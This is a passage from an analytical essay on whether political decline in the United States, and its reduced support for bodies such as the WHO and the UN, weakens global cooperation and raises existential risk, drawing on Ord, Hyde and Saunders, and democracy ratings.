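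Kahler's forecast is persuasive, but it gives a finance minister little to act on because it doesn't separate institutions worth sustaining from those that need replacing. Waiting is also hard to reconcile with his view that the United States will never again be a reliable anchor. Waiting makes sense for a treaty secretariat, which costs a few million a year to keep open, because a later American government could rejoin the treaty. It makes much less sense for a laboratory, whose staff will have found other jobs by then.

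### Caps, dues, endowments and reserves

Institutions can also reduce their exposure individually, for example by limiting any member's share of the dues. The UN's present ceiling is 22%. In 1985 the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme suggested a ceiling of about 10%. Under today's scale the United States owes 22% and China about 20%, so a 10% ceiling would shift 22 percentage points onto the other members, which now pay 58%. Their combined bill would rise by 38%, which is probably why they have never voted for it.

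A second weakness is that low pledges from other donors can also reduce American funding, because American law limits the United States to 33% of total contributions to the Global Fund. At the Fund's pledging conference in November 2025, donors promised $11.34 billion, including $4.6 billion from the United States. Germany's pledge was 23% smaller than its last one. The other donors' $6.74 billion would allow an American contribution of only about $3.3 billion, so the Fund could not receive roughly $1.3 billion of the American pledge unless others gave more.

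WHO members chose to raise dues instead. According to the WHO, they agreed in 2022 that dues should cover half of the base budget by 2030–31, up from 16% of the approved budget in 2020–21, and in May 2025 they approved a second 20% increase. Without the United States, dues should bring in about $1.08 billion over 2026 and 2027, a quarter of the base budget. If that budget stays the same size, the remaining members will have to double their dues to reach half. Some may find the money by reducing their voluntary gifts, which would make the WHO's income steadier but not larger.

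In theory, a tax reserved for a specific purpose avoids the yearly argument over the budget. French levies on airline tickets and financial transactions raised more than €700 million a year for health and climate funds until the government redirected the money to the general treasury.

An endowment is much harder for a government to raid. The Crop Trust, which helps to pay for the world's seed collections, lives partly on an endowment of roughly $300 million. If an endowment can safely pay out 4% a year, it must be 25 times as large as the annual cost:

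- American dues to the climate secretariat: €9 million × 25 = €225 million
- The WHO's base budget: about $2.1 billion × 25 ≈ $53 billion

A few rich donors could provide the first sum, but not the second. Endowments therefore suit small, steady work, such as maintaining reference gases or a database of genetic sequences. Even then, donors have to pay for 25 years of work at once, and may reasonably prefer to spend the money on people who are ill now.

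Reserves cost less because they only have to cover a delay. The UN keeps a working capital fund of $250 million for its regular budget of about $3.45 billion, enough for 26 days. The fund is of little help when a member pays months late, and it cannot replace dues that are never paid. The UN's financial rules have worsened the shortage by requiring it to credit members with unspent money, even when the money went unspent because dues never arrived. In January 2026, Guterres asked members to change those rules.

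### Copies and second homes

Data are the cheapest form of American support to protect. In early 2025 Harvard Law School's library published a copy of more than 311,000 datasets listed on the American government's data website. The copy takes up 16 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive, although checking and describing the files takes far more work than storing them. A copy doesn't include later data, so it can't replace an agency's measurements if they stop. The daily exchange between GenBank and its European and Japanese partners gives stronger protection because all three also collect new sequences, but it requires paying three sets of staff.

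Laboratories can share work in the same way, as the flu network's seven centres do, but governments have had to pay for the centres' overlapping skills for decades. Few governments would start paying for such duplication while cutting their budgets.

A single new host is easier to arrange. Germany put up an initial $100 million for the centre for epidemic intelligence that the WHO opened in Berlin in 2021. This moved some of the WHO's work away from Geneva and Washington, but it also tied that work to another donor that is cutting its aid. Fanjul and colleagues cite projections that German aid will fall from 0.82% of national income in 2023 to 0.43% by 2029.

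Staff on loan are the hardest support to protect, because their governments can recall them. The WHO could instead hire its own specialists, whom no government could order home. Twenty-four of them would cost $6 million a year, assuming $250,000 each. But a CDC scientist on loan could also call a colleague in Atlanta and have a sample tested that night, and hiring specialists directly would not replace that access.

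## What changes if the cause is political decline inside the United States?

A government deciding whether to pay for its own disease laboratory will want to know why American support fell. If voters chose a different policy, the next election may reverse it. If presidents now face fewer limits at home, a new president could restore the support, but nobody could count on it lasting. If agencies have lost the staff who did the work, even a president who wants to help may be unable to.

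### Three causes, and how long each takes to undo

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, legislatures and other limits on those who govern. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which depends on staff, expertise, money and working agencies. A government can lawfully change its policy without democratic backsliding or a loss of state capacity.

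| Cause | American example | What would undo it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful change of policy | Leaving the Paris Agreement | A notice from a new president | 30 days for the agreement alone; about four months if the country must first rejoin the climate convention and the Senate need not vote again |
| Democratic backsliding | Withholding money that Congress approved | Courts and Congress enforcing the limits again, under presidents of both parties | Years, with possible relapses |
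| Loss of state capacity | Dismissing disease specialists and negotiators | Hiring and training | Ten years or more for the most experienced staff |

The middle row is the hardest to estimate. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists ten countries that are regaining democracy after losing some of it. Guatemala elected an opposition president in 2023 and had recovered fully by 2025. Poland also changed government in 2023 but is still below its 2015 level. Zambia restored its democracy by 2022 and lost it again in 2025 under the same government.

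The causes also overlap. A president who can ignore Congress can close an agency quickly, and the staff will have found other jobs by the time a court or a new Congress objects.

### Hyde and Saunders on domestic constraint

The political scientists Susan Hyde and Elizabeth Saunders made the fullest argument that American backsliding damages global cooperation, in the journal *International Organization* in 2025. It rests on "domestic audience constraint", meaning the limits that voters, legislators, courts and officials at home place on a leader's foreign policy. The steps are:

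1. Most democracies constrain their leaders more than most dictatorships do. Leaders can escape for a while, for example by acting in secret, but in a healthy democracy they risk paying for it later.
2. Constraint helps a country abroad. Its policies change less abruptly, others find its threats and promises easier to believe, and it keeps its agreements. Leaders who need many people's votes also have more reason to pay for public goods such as science.
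3. Fragmented information, extreme polarisation and the security politics that followed the Cold War have weakened constraint in the United States.
4. Trump's second term removed most of what was left, so the country now has in effect the foreign policy of a "personalist" regime, one built around a single leader.
5. The United States is therefore losing the advantages in step 2, and with them both the willingness and the capacity to support global governance.

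Step 3 combines three separate developments. When a few television channels reached almost everyone, people saw the news because little else was on. Cable let them avoid it, and social media let politicians speak only to their own supporters. Polarisation means those supporters stand by a president whatever he does, and few of them believe criticism from the other party. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave presidents broad powers over war and surveillance, and both Congress and the courts were reluctant to check a president at war. Barack Obama campaigned against such powers, then used them for drone strikes.

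For step 4, Hyde and Saunders point to the Senate's failure to convict Trump over the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity, and Trump's choice of loyal advisers. They expect that a later president who wants the United States to lead again will find that it no longer has the means.

### Can the findings be reversed?

Step 5 is the weakest. Hyde and Saunders describe it as a thought experiment that inverts an earlier finding: constrained governments are better at keeping promises, so a government that loses its constraints should be worse at it. But the earlier studies mostly compared democracies with dictatorships, which also differ in wealth, trade and allies. A rich democracy that loses some of its checks keeps its wealth, and for a time its allies, so it may not behave like a typical dictatorship. Hyde and Saunders also cite research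 showing that some dictators face nearly as much constraint as elected leaders.

Domestic checks on presidents have often kept the United States out of international institutions or limited its support for them. The Senate refused to join the League of Nations after the First World War and rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Congress held back UN dues in the 1990s, and laws it had passed stopped payments to UNESCO that Obama wanted to make. Obama took the country into the Paris Agreement without a new Senate vote, which he would almost certainly have lost. Weaker checks make it easier for a president to join institutions as well as leave them. They should therefore produce larger swings in policy, and whether average support falls depends on who wins elections.

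Large swings can do harm even when the average stays the same. Suppose a foreign government is considering a joint laboratory that needs American support through three presidential elections. With invented figures:

- Each election has a 10% chance of ending the support: 0.9³ ≈ 73% chance that it lasts
- Each election has a 50% chance of ending it, because the parties reverse each other's policies: 0.5³ ≈ 13%

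In the second case, the foreign government would be sensible to refuse, however keen the current president was. That case isn't far-fetched, since the United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement twice in ten years. But two polarised parties taking turns in office could produce these swings even with every check on the president intact. The strongest part of the argument is therefore about polarisation, and it would hold even if American democracy were healthy.

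### National power and personal rule

*The Effects of U.S. Democratic Backsliding on U.S. Power* (Carothers, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at American influence. Carothers, who directs the democracy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks backsliding makes the United States less attractive to other democracies, less reliable, less competent in its decisions, and more likely to use its power for its leaders' private gain.

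Carothers's main example of unreliability is Iran. Obama signed a nuclear deal, Trump abandoned it, Biden tried to restart talks, and Trump went to war in February 2026 and then sought a new agreement. Carothers also thinks the White House attacked without properly analysing how Iran might respond, for instance by closing the Strait of Hormuz.

Carothers considers the opposite view, that leaders with fewer limits act faster and can impose short-term pain for long-term gain. Trump's capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, might support it. But he replies that Franklin Roosevelt and Obama also took large risks, Roosevelt with D-Day and Obama with the raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

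Carothers relies on examples, and in some it is hard to separate the effects of backsliding from those of Trump's policies. Canada, for example, would have resented tariffs and threats of annexation even if the president had respected every court order. Carothers doesn't claim a general law, since he thinks American power depended unusually heavily on the country's standing as a successful democracy.

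*Further Back to the Future* (Goddard and Newman, 2025) describes a more radical possibility, which it calls "neo-royalism". In this order, small groups of relatives, loyalists and rich allies around a ruler matter more than states do, much as dynasties did in sixteenth-century Europe. These "cliques" exchange protection and access for money and status, and cooperation becomes a private good that the ruler hands out to reward obedience. Such a ruler would have little interest in eradicating polio, because the benefits would also reach people who had given him nothing. He would prefer separate deals with each country that he could cancel.

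Trump's health agreements with individual governments fit that description, as does the draft that tied Zambia's health money to its minerals. But ordinary hard bargaining explains them equally well, because the minerals would have gone to American industry in general. One of Goddard and Newman's own examples, Nvidia's agreement to hand over 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales in China, has the same problem, because the money was to go to the government. Qatar's gift of an aircraft and Vietnam's fast approval of a Trump family property project are better evidence. Goddard and Newman say they are not predicting that neo-royalism will win. They note that personal rule is vulnerable when the ruler leaves, but they expect a contested succession to bring conflict, not necessarily a return to the old order.

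### How far has American democracy declined?

Nord and colleagues work for or with the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which asks several experts on each country to answer detailed questions. A statistical model combines the answers and allows for some experts being stricter than others. The institute's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections and the checks on those who win them. The United States scored 0.57 for 2025, its lowest since 1965, according to *U.S. democracy ratings hit new lows as public dissatisfaction grows, report finds* (2026). For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not class it as a liberal democracy.

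The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest in over a century, while the scores for elections held steady. If these scores are right, step 4 of Hyde and Saunders's argument holds for Congress but not for voters.

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a survey of 568 political scientists, who rated American democracy from 0 to 100 in July 2026. The average was 60, up from 53 in April 2025 but below the 67 of November 2024. For comparison, recent ratings were 60 for Mexico, 63 for Poland and 83 for Britain. In describing American democracy, 55% chose free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, and 41% chose unfair elections with weak checks.

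*Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding, but Their Bias Is Showing*, published by the conservative opinion site Liberty Nation, accuses the Bright Line Watch experts of partisanship. It reports that their rating of American democracy fell from 60 to 56 after American forces captured Maduro. That operation changed no American court or election, although Trump launched it without Congress's approval, which some experts may have counted against him. Ratings that are always too harsh can still be compared over time, but if the experts become harsher whenever they dislike the president, part of the fall since 2024 does not reflect a real decline. Bright Line Watch itself adjusts its experts' forecasts for a record of "excess pessimism".

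Andrew Little and Anne Meng made a more serious academic criticism in 2024. They argued that expert ratings showed a worldwide decline in democracy, while objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, did not. Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit also lowered their scores for the United States, but they too rely on analysts' judgement, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

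Some evidence of decline also relies on memory, which can be unreliable. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) reports that judges, lawyers and law professors see the rule of law at its lowest in at least a decade. It was the first joint survey of its kind, so the comparison probably relies on what respondents remember. Bright Line Watch found that Democrats now rate American democracy in 2017 at 63, but rated it 56 at the time.

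### Money that Congress had approved

One way to check the experts' judgment is to see whether the president spends the money Congress approves. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 after Richard Nixon refused to spend approved funds. The act lets a president who asks Congress to cancel funding withhold the money for 45 days while Congress decides. If Congress does not agree, the president must release it.

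In the summer of 2025, Trump tried two ways of cancelling spending that Congress had already approved. In July Congress passed a law, at his request, cancelling about $9 billion, most of it foreign aid, after senators removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR, the American HIV programme. That cancellation was a lawful change of policy. In late August he asked to cancel another $4.9 billion, including $521 million for dues to international organisations. He asked so late that the money would expire on 30 September, before the end of the 45 days Congress has to consider such a request.

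GAO, Congress's auditor, considers this manoeuvre illegal. A federal judge ordered the administration to spend the money, but the Supreme Court let it hold back about $4 billion while the case continued. The justices thought the 1974 law probably prevented aid groups from suing. Although their order was provisional, the money expired.

HIV payments also fell by nearly a third in 2025, even though Congress kept the appropriation steady. Congress's weaker control over the president explains much of the drop in health aid. It explains less of the exit from the WHO, since the House of Representatives voted in 2026 to bar payments to the organisation.

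### Lost staff

In January 2026 *Science* reported that more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science or health had left the federal government during 2025, about 14% of such staff. The health department planned to cut its staff from about 82,000 to 62,000. According to Carothers, the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy in the White House, lost about 80% of its staff, and more than 100 ambassadors' posts were still vacant more than a year into Trump's term.

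Cutting staff is not always backsliding. A 1994 law under President Clinton required the government to cut about 270,000 jobs, and many of the people who left in 2025 retired or resigned. But Carothers describes loyalty tests and punishment of officials who had served earlier presidents, which make the remaining staff afraid to give unwelcome advice. Refilling every post might not remove that fear. The Supreme Court also made dismissals easier in *Trump v. Slaughter* by striking down the job protections of the heads of independent agencies.

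### The elections of November 2026

In the week of the 2026 midterm elections, Democrats had won at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and a clear majority in the House, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027.

Some scholars had expected much worse. E-International Relations' *The End of US Democracy and the Implications for International Relations*, an essay from early 2025, suggested that US liberal democracy was probably in its last months. In *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, Langfitt (2026) quotes the Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky, who lists the administration's attempts to tilt the vote, such as redrawing districts and restricting postal ballots, and credits lawyers and courts with stopping many of them. The White House told Langfitt that Trump had done more than any other president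 to ensure free and fair elections. In WAMC's *After the 'blue wave,' what is the state of American democracy?* (2026), Robert Shapiro of Columbia University stresses that the Constitution leaves it to the states to run elections.

Two-thirds of Americans thought the midterms were free and fair, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms 'free and fair'* (2026). Trump accepted the results at first but has since withdrawn his acceptance.

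Scholars still disagree about what the result shows. McFaul (2026), in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, thinks Trump's autocratic project is "winding down". A month earlier, Levitsky and Lucan Way wrote that the United States had become "competitive authoritarian", meaning that it holds real elections but the government tilts them in its own favour. A lost election does not refute their view, because such governments can lose, as ruling parties in Hungary and Serbia did in 2026. But it is evidence that American voters can still constrain a president.

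They may not constrain Trump on existential risk, health or climate, because few people are likely to have voted over issues such as WHO dues. Brendan Nyhan, who helps run Bright Line Watch, told Langfitt that voters were mainly rejecting Trump's handling of the economy and the war in Iran.

Congress will be able to block Trump's bills, reject his appointees and investigate his administration, according to Boston 25 News' *The Latest* (2026). It can also write stricter conditions into spending laws, but Trump can veto those laws. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators, at least eleven more than the Democrats will have. Congress cannot send a delegation to a climate summit or lend a scientist to the WHO. If the Senate rejects more nominees, more embassies may remain without an ambassador. The new majority can therefore prevent further cuts more easily than it can reverse those already made.

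Recovery depends more on the 2028 presidential election. In July the Bright Line Watch experts expected their rating of US democracy to be 72 by 2032 if a Democrat won, 67 if the winner was a Republican Trump had not endorsed, and 49 if the winner was a Republican he had endorsed.

### The case for an ordinary change of policy

The administration attributes its withdrawals to faults in the institutions rather than to backsliding. In his order on the WHO, Trump accused it of mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic, resisting reform, giving in to political pressure from its members, and charging the United States far more than China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the 66 bodies on the January 2026 list wasteful, badly run, redundant or hostile to American interests. The administration also wants other countries to pay more, both for these institutions and for their own health services.

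Some of the American complaints about the WHO are fair. An independent review in 2021 found that the WHO could have declared an emergency over COVID-19 at least a week earlier than it did. China has the world's second-largest economy and until recently gave the WHO little beyond its dues. The complaint about unfair dues is weaker, because the American share is capped at 22%, below the country's 26% share of world output. Most of the gap between American and Chinese contributions came from voluntary payments, which the United States could have reduced without leaving. But the United States did win a permanent discount on its UN dues in 2000 by withholding payment, so an administration might reasonably expect pressure to work again.

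The United States also left institutions when hardly anyone doubted its democracy. It quit the ILO under Carter and UNESCO under Reagan, and George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Voters returned Trump to office in 2024 after he had left the Paris Agreement and tried to leave the WHO. *Domestic Politics and International Organizations* (Bowen, Broz and Schneider, 2025) models policy towards international bodies as depending on how much weight citizens give to people in other countries. On that view, a cut in support can be the result of domestic institutions carrying out what voters want.

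Voters' wishes are less clear than either side suggests. In a 2023 AP-NORC poll, about seven in ten Americans said the country spent too much on helping other countries. Yet in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about eight in ten favoured sending medicine, food and clothing to poorer countries. About seven in ten voters in the 2026 midterms thought Congress was doing too little to check the president, according to the Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026).

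A rich country can cut aid without becoming less democratic, and Europe is the best comparison for the United States. Elected governments in Britain, Germany and France cut aid at the same time, and voters' worries about defence and their own living costs are enough to explain the cuts. V-Dem added Britain to its list of countries becoming less democratic in 2025, but not Germany or France.

Political decline does help explain how the United States cut aid. Britain announced its reduction in February 2025 and phased it in over two years, which gave clinics and ministries time to plan. Trump froze foreign aid on his first day back in office, and his administration then ended most global health awards without waiting for Congress. The sudden stop interrupted many patients' HIV treatment. Under a president with the same views and a Congress that defended its power over spending, the United States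 would probably still have cut aid, but more slowly and with more warning.

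## Does weaker American support raise existential risk?

The aid cuts of 2025 probably cost many lives and may have let an Ebola outbreak grow, but neither threatened humanity's survival. Writers who think American withdrawal adds to existential risk mostly argue that it does so indirectly, by leaving the world less able to deal with other dangers. They rely on Ord's concept of an existential risk factor.

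### How Ord measures a risk factor

A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Ord measures it by asking how much the total risk would fall if the factor disappeared:

contribution of a factor = total risk as things stand − total risk without the factor

In the 2020 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord put the total existential risk over the coming century at about one in six. He guessed that a guarantee against war between great powers would remove about a tenth of that risk, because governments would build fewer weapons and cooperate more. By that estimate, great-power war contributes about one in 60, far more than asteroids. He guessed that climate change, as a risk factor, contributes between one in 1,000 and one in 100, mainly because it uses up governments' capacity to solve other problems.

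These contributions overlap, so they can add up to more than the total risk. Trust between governments might reduce the danger of both war and a reckless race to build AI, and the calculation for each would count the same benefit.

Ord also called the concept of a risk factor dangerous. Almost any good cause, such as better schools, might lower existential risk slightly, so people can use the concept to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. American political decline easily meets his definition of a risk factor, but it is much harder to show that it is a large one.

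### The argument, step by step

1. International institutions reduce existential risk.
2. They need American support to do so.
3. If that support ended, replacement would be too slow or too small.
4. Political decline inside the United States would end that support.
5. So American political decline is an existential risk factor.

Institutions reduce some existential risks, but Ord thinks most of the risk comes from areas where institutions are weakest. The table lists his 2020 estimates alongside the main international arrangements.

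| Hazard | Ord's estimate of existential risk over a century | Main international arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | 1 in 10 | A network of testing institutes with hardly any budget, and a UN panel that cannot bind anyone |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | The Biological Weapons Convention, with four staff, and the WHO |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | IAEA inspections, but no treaty limits on American and Russian long-range weapons |
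| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | The climate convention and the Paris Agreement |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | The WHO |

AI and engineered pandemics account for about four-fifths of Ord's total. These estimates are one philosopher's judgements, and others give lower figures. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. At 5%, AI would still be the largest risk in the table.

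The WHO's work also matters for engineered pandemics, because health workers would detect one in much the same way as a natural outbreak. But Ord wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that neither the WHO nor the CDC had lived up to the very high regard he had for them before COVID-19. Agreements between rival governments may have mattered more. Ord estimated the existential risk from nuclear war as fairly low, partly because nobody had shown how an all-out war with current arsenals could lead to extinction. But two years before New START expired, he thought the United States and Russia would most likely build up their arsenals again.

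Only some American support can be replaced. Other members can pay the American dues, but they can't consent to inspections of American missiles or give testers access to American AI models.

Other funders can fail to replace American support even when only money is missing. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, used to supply about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. Ord reports that when it left the field, funding collapsed and experts had to find other careers. Vaccine development has more alternatives to American support. Several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, and British and German scientists designed two of the main ones.

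The link between political decline and lost support is weaker than the argument implies. Hyde and Saunders expect a president who faces few limits at home to support less global cooperation, but healthy democracies can also cut their support, as Germany and France did. The calculation should therefore include only the support lost because of political decline, not cuts that voters would have chosen anyway.

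### An essay on American destabilisation

*Destabilization of the United States* (Yelnats T.J., 2024) makes a broader version of the case. It expands a 2022 entry to a competition for new causes, and was posted the day after a gunman tried to kill Trump on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Yelnats T.J. uses "destabilisation" to mean authoritarian rule or civil conflict, and thinks that a failed attempt to seize power is the most likely cause of a civil conflict. Yelnats T.J. also thinks that extreme polarisation drives both, and sees no sign of it easing.

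The essay describes several ways in which destabilisation could raise existential risk:

- Great-power war: A weaker United States would have a smaller lead over China, which would encourage military competition in AI and biology. A civil conflict could also put American nuclear weapons in the wrong hands.
- AI: An authoritarian government would want AI for controlling its own population and might ignore experts who warned about safety.
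- Biological risk: The main centres of work on biosecurity, as on AI safety, are in the United States, so conflict there would disrupt them.
- Climate: The government would stop cutting emissions and stop pressing others to do so.
- Donors and researchers: In a 2019 survey, 39% of people in the movement were American, and most of the money pledged to it came from a few American fortunes.

The author's ranking of climate as the most important of these is hard to defend, because the estimates in the table put climate far below AI and engineered pandemics. Extreme warming also looks less likely than it once did. Ord points out that emissions are well below the worst path scientists had considered, and the IPCC has narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

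The worry about donors was partly right, though for a different reason. Yelnats T.J. imagined an authoritarian president shutting down Facebook, which would destroy much of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. The 2022 draft also counted on money from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November because of fraud, not politics. A field that relies on two or three fortunes can lose much of its funding even in a politically stable country.

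Most of these dangers would come directly from the United States, not through international institutions. The essay therefore supports the claim that American decline is dangerous better than the claim that the danger comes from lost American support for those institutions.

### Probabilities and doubts

Yelnats T.J. estimated in 2022 that the United States had a 60% chance of destabilisation within ten years, and considered 15% the lowest reasonable figure. Mike Berkowitz, who ran a network of democracy funders, gave a 50% chance that American democracy would fail within four to six years, most likely through an illegitimate election. That period is 2026 to 2028, and the next presidential election is in 2028.

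The essay also uses a figure from the political scientist Barbara Walter. In a dataset from a CIA-sponsored task force, countries that were partly democratic and had politics organised around ethnic groups had a 4% chance of civil conflict each year, or about 34% over ten years (1 − 0.96¹⁰). But most ratings at the time classed the United States as a democracy. Walter also conceded that partial democracy might just be a sign of weak government, which the United States does not have. The author was unsure whether the figure applied to the United States.

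The author hesitated mainly because many intelligent people had reached different conclusions. Millions of Americans said the 2020 election had been stolen, but only thousands came to the Capitol on 6 January 2021, which suggests much talk of violence doesn't lead to violence. The author had predicted tens of thousands of violent Trump supporters. The author had very little confidence in most of the remedies, which ranged from new voting systems to security details for politicians.

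Several forum commenters thought the essay too partisan. One listed authoritarian tendencies among Democrats, such as pressing social media companies to remove posts, and another replied that none of them compared with trying to overturn an election. A third said that a movement of mostly left-leaning people, with a prominent Democratic donor, would struggle to persuade conservatives that it wanted to reduce polarisation.

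Another reader thought the realistic bad case was Hungary, where election rules were biased and the media came under pressure, but voters still chose the government and the economy kept working. Hungarian voters removed their ruling party in 2026, which makes that case look less permanent. Forecasters also gave much lower figures for civil war. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, 714 people put the chance of one before 2031 at 4%, while 114 traders on Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, put it at 15% before 2030. The two questions defined civil war differently.

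One reader made a more basic objection, that division between countries matters more than division within one. If the United States and China race to build AI without caution, the reader argued, it makes little difference whether the American government is democratic.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, is more cautious. Its *Safeguarding liberal democracy* describes the problem as "sometimes recommended", below the organization's top priorities, and calls its analysis exploratory. 80,000 Hours thinks liberal democracies are better for science and growth, and perhaps for peace, and that a government accountable to its people is more likely to develop AI safely. It also gives the opposite argument, that an authoritarian government faces less commercial pressure and might find it easier to shut down a dangerous project. Overall, it considers stronger democratic norms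 more likely than not to be good for the long-run future. But many people already work on protecting democracy, and 80,000 Hours is unsure what more would help.

### Dues matter less than weapons and AI companies

A United States that paid all its dues but raced recklessly to build AI would probably add more to existential risk than one that left the WHO but regulated its laboratories well. Unpaid American dues could leave the IAEA short of inspectors, but a mistaken American decision to launch nuclear weapons could kill billions.

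Shulman and Thornley list three steps that Ord recommends for reducing nuclear risk. The United States could take its land-based missiles off high alert on its own. It would need Russia's agreement to restore the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles until 2019. Only the third step, strengthening the IAEA, goes through an international institution.

Cooperation still matters despite this objection, because a government may be willing to limit its weapons or slow its AI companies only if a rival does the same, and it then needs a way to check. But the objection does mean that annual payments to international bodies are a poor measure of how much the United States affects existential risk.

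### Could a weaker United States lower some risks?

Competition among American AI companies gives each a reason to neglect safety. If American decline slowed them down, researchers might have more time to make advanced systems safe. But Chinese companies would probably catch up, and a closer race could be more dangerous. A decline that removed the limits on the president without affecting the companies would not give researchers more time.

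Some American money has also paid for risky work. In "gain-of-function" research, scientists make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious to study it. Ord worries about this research because pathogens escape from laboratories more often than people realise. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in China and other countries with weak oversight. Unless another funder took over, that cut probably made the world slightly safer.

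### Self-interest as a reason to keep paying

A government that cared only about its own citizens would still want to prevent a catastrophe that could kill them. Shulman and Thornley make this case with the kind of cost-benefit analysis American agencies already use for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over a century: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from a full-scale nuclear war, which humanity would probably survive.

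- Chance of at least one catastrophe in a century: 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%
- Chance in a decade, if the risk is constant: about 1.85%
- An American's chance of dying in one this decade: 5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1%, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident

They then consider a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, AI safety research and work to reduce nuclear risk. They put its cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points:

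- American lives saved on average: about 181,500
- Value at $7 million a life: about $1.27 trillion
- Value today, discounted at 7% a year for ten years: about $646 billion

The benefits exceed the costs even with a low value for each life and a high discount rate. The weakest estimate is the 0.1-point cut in risk, which is a judgement. If the package cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points, the costs would exceed the benefits on these assumptions.

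International institutions would receive very little of this money. Shulman and Thornley include $80 million a year for the Biological Weapons Convention, 57 times the budget that Ord reported in 2020. By their method, spending that much for ten years, or $800 million in total, would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 800,000.

American support for preventing catastrophes could therefore survive a loss of interest in international cooperation. The Trump administration has continued testing AI models while leaving the WHO. But governments had the same reason to act before 2025 and mostly did not. Ord found spending on defence against future pandemics disappointingly weak in Britain after COVID-19, and even weaker in the United States. Self-interest also leaves some projects unfunded. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion project that would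 cut the risk by the same 0.1 points. It would cost too much for the United States alone but would be worthwhile if several countries shared the bill.

Their argument also assumes that the government wants to protect its citizens and listens to evidence about how to do so. Political decline would make both less likely, so self-interest would be least reliable when it is most needed.

### A worked estimate

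The argument about institutions can be expressed as a product of three numbers. The inputs below are invented, although the range for the chance of decline uses the essay's 15% and 60%.

- Chance that the United States suffers a lasting political decline: 30%
- Average fall in international cooperation over the century if it does, after others have replaced what they can: 25%
- Rise in total existential risk if all cooperation ended: 10%

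If risk rises in proportion to the loss of cooperation, decline raises total risk by 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.75% of its value. If total risk is one in six, the increase is about one in 800, compared with Ord's estimate of one in 60 for great-power war. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
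| Chance of decline | 15% | 0.375% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Fall in cooperation | 10% | 0.3% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Rise in risk if cooperation ended | 1% | 0.075% | 50% | 3.75% |

Doubling any input doubles the answer, so the most uncertain input contributes most to the uncertainty in the result. The range for how much cooperation matters changes the result by a factor of fifty, while the range for the chance of decline changes it by a factor of four. Better forecasts of American politics would not settle the disagreement over how much cooperation matters. Someone who considers only today's small institutions might put that figure at 1%, while someone who thinks survival depends on the United States and China agreeing to limit AI might choose 50% or more.

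How much a fall in cooperation matters also depends on its timing. If cooperation halves for twenty years and then recovers, the average fall over the century is only 10%. But if most of the century's AI risk comes in those twenty years, the average fall weighted by risk is close to 50%.

Changes in American conduct can affect risk more than the loss of cooperation does. Suppose decline also led the United States to handle its own weapons and AI companies worse, and this raised total risk by 5%. With a 30% chance of decline, that adds an expected 1.5%, twice the 0.75% from lost cooperation. If decline instead slowed the AI race and lowered total risk by 5%, the net effect, including lost cooperation, would be a 0.75% reduction, and American decline would not be a risk factor.
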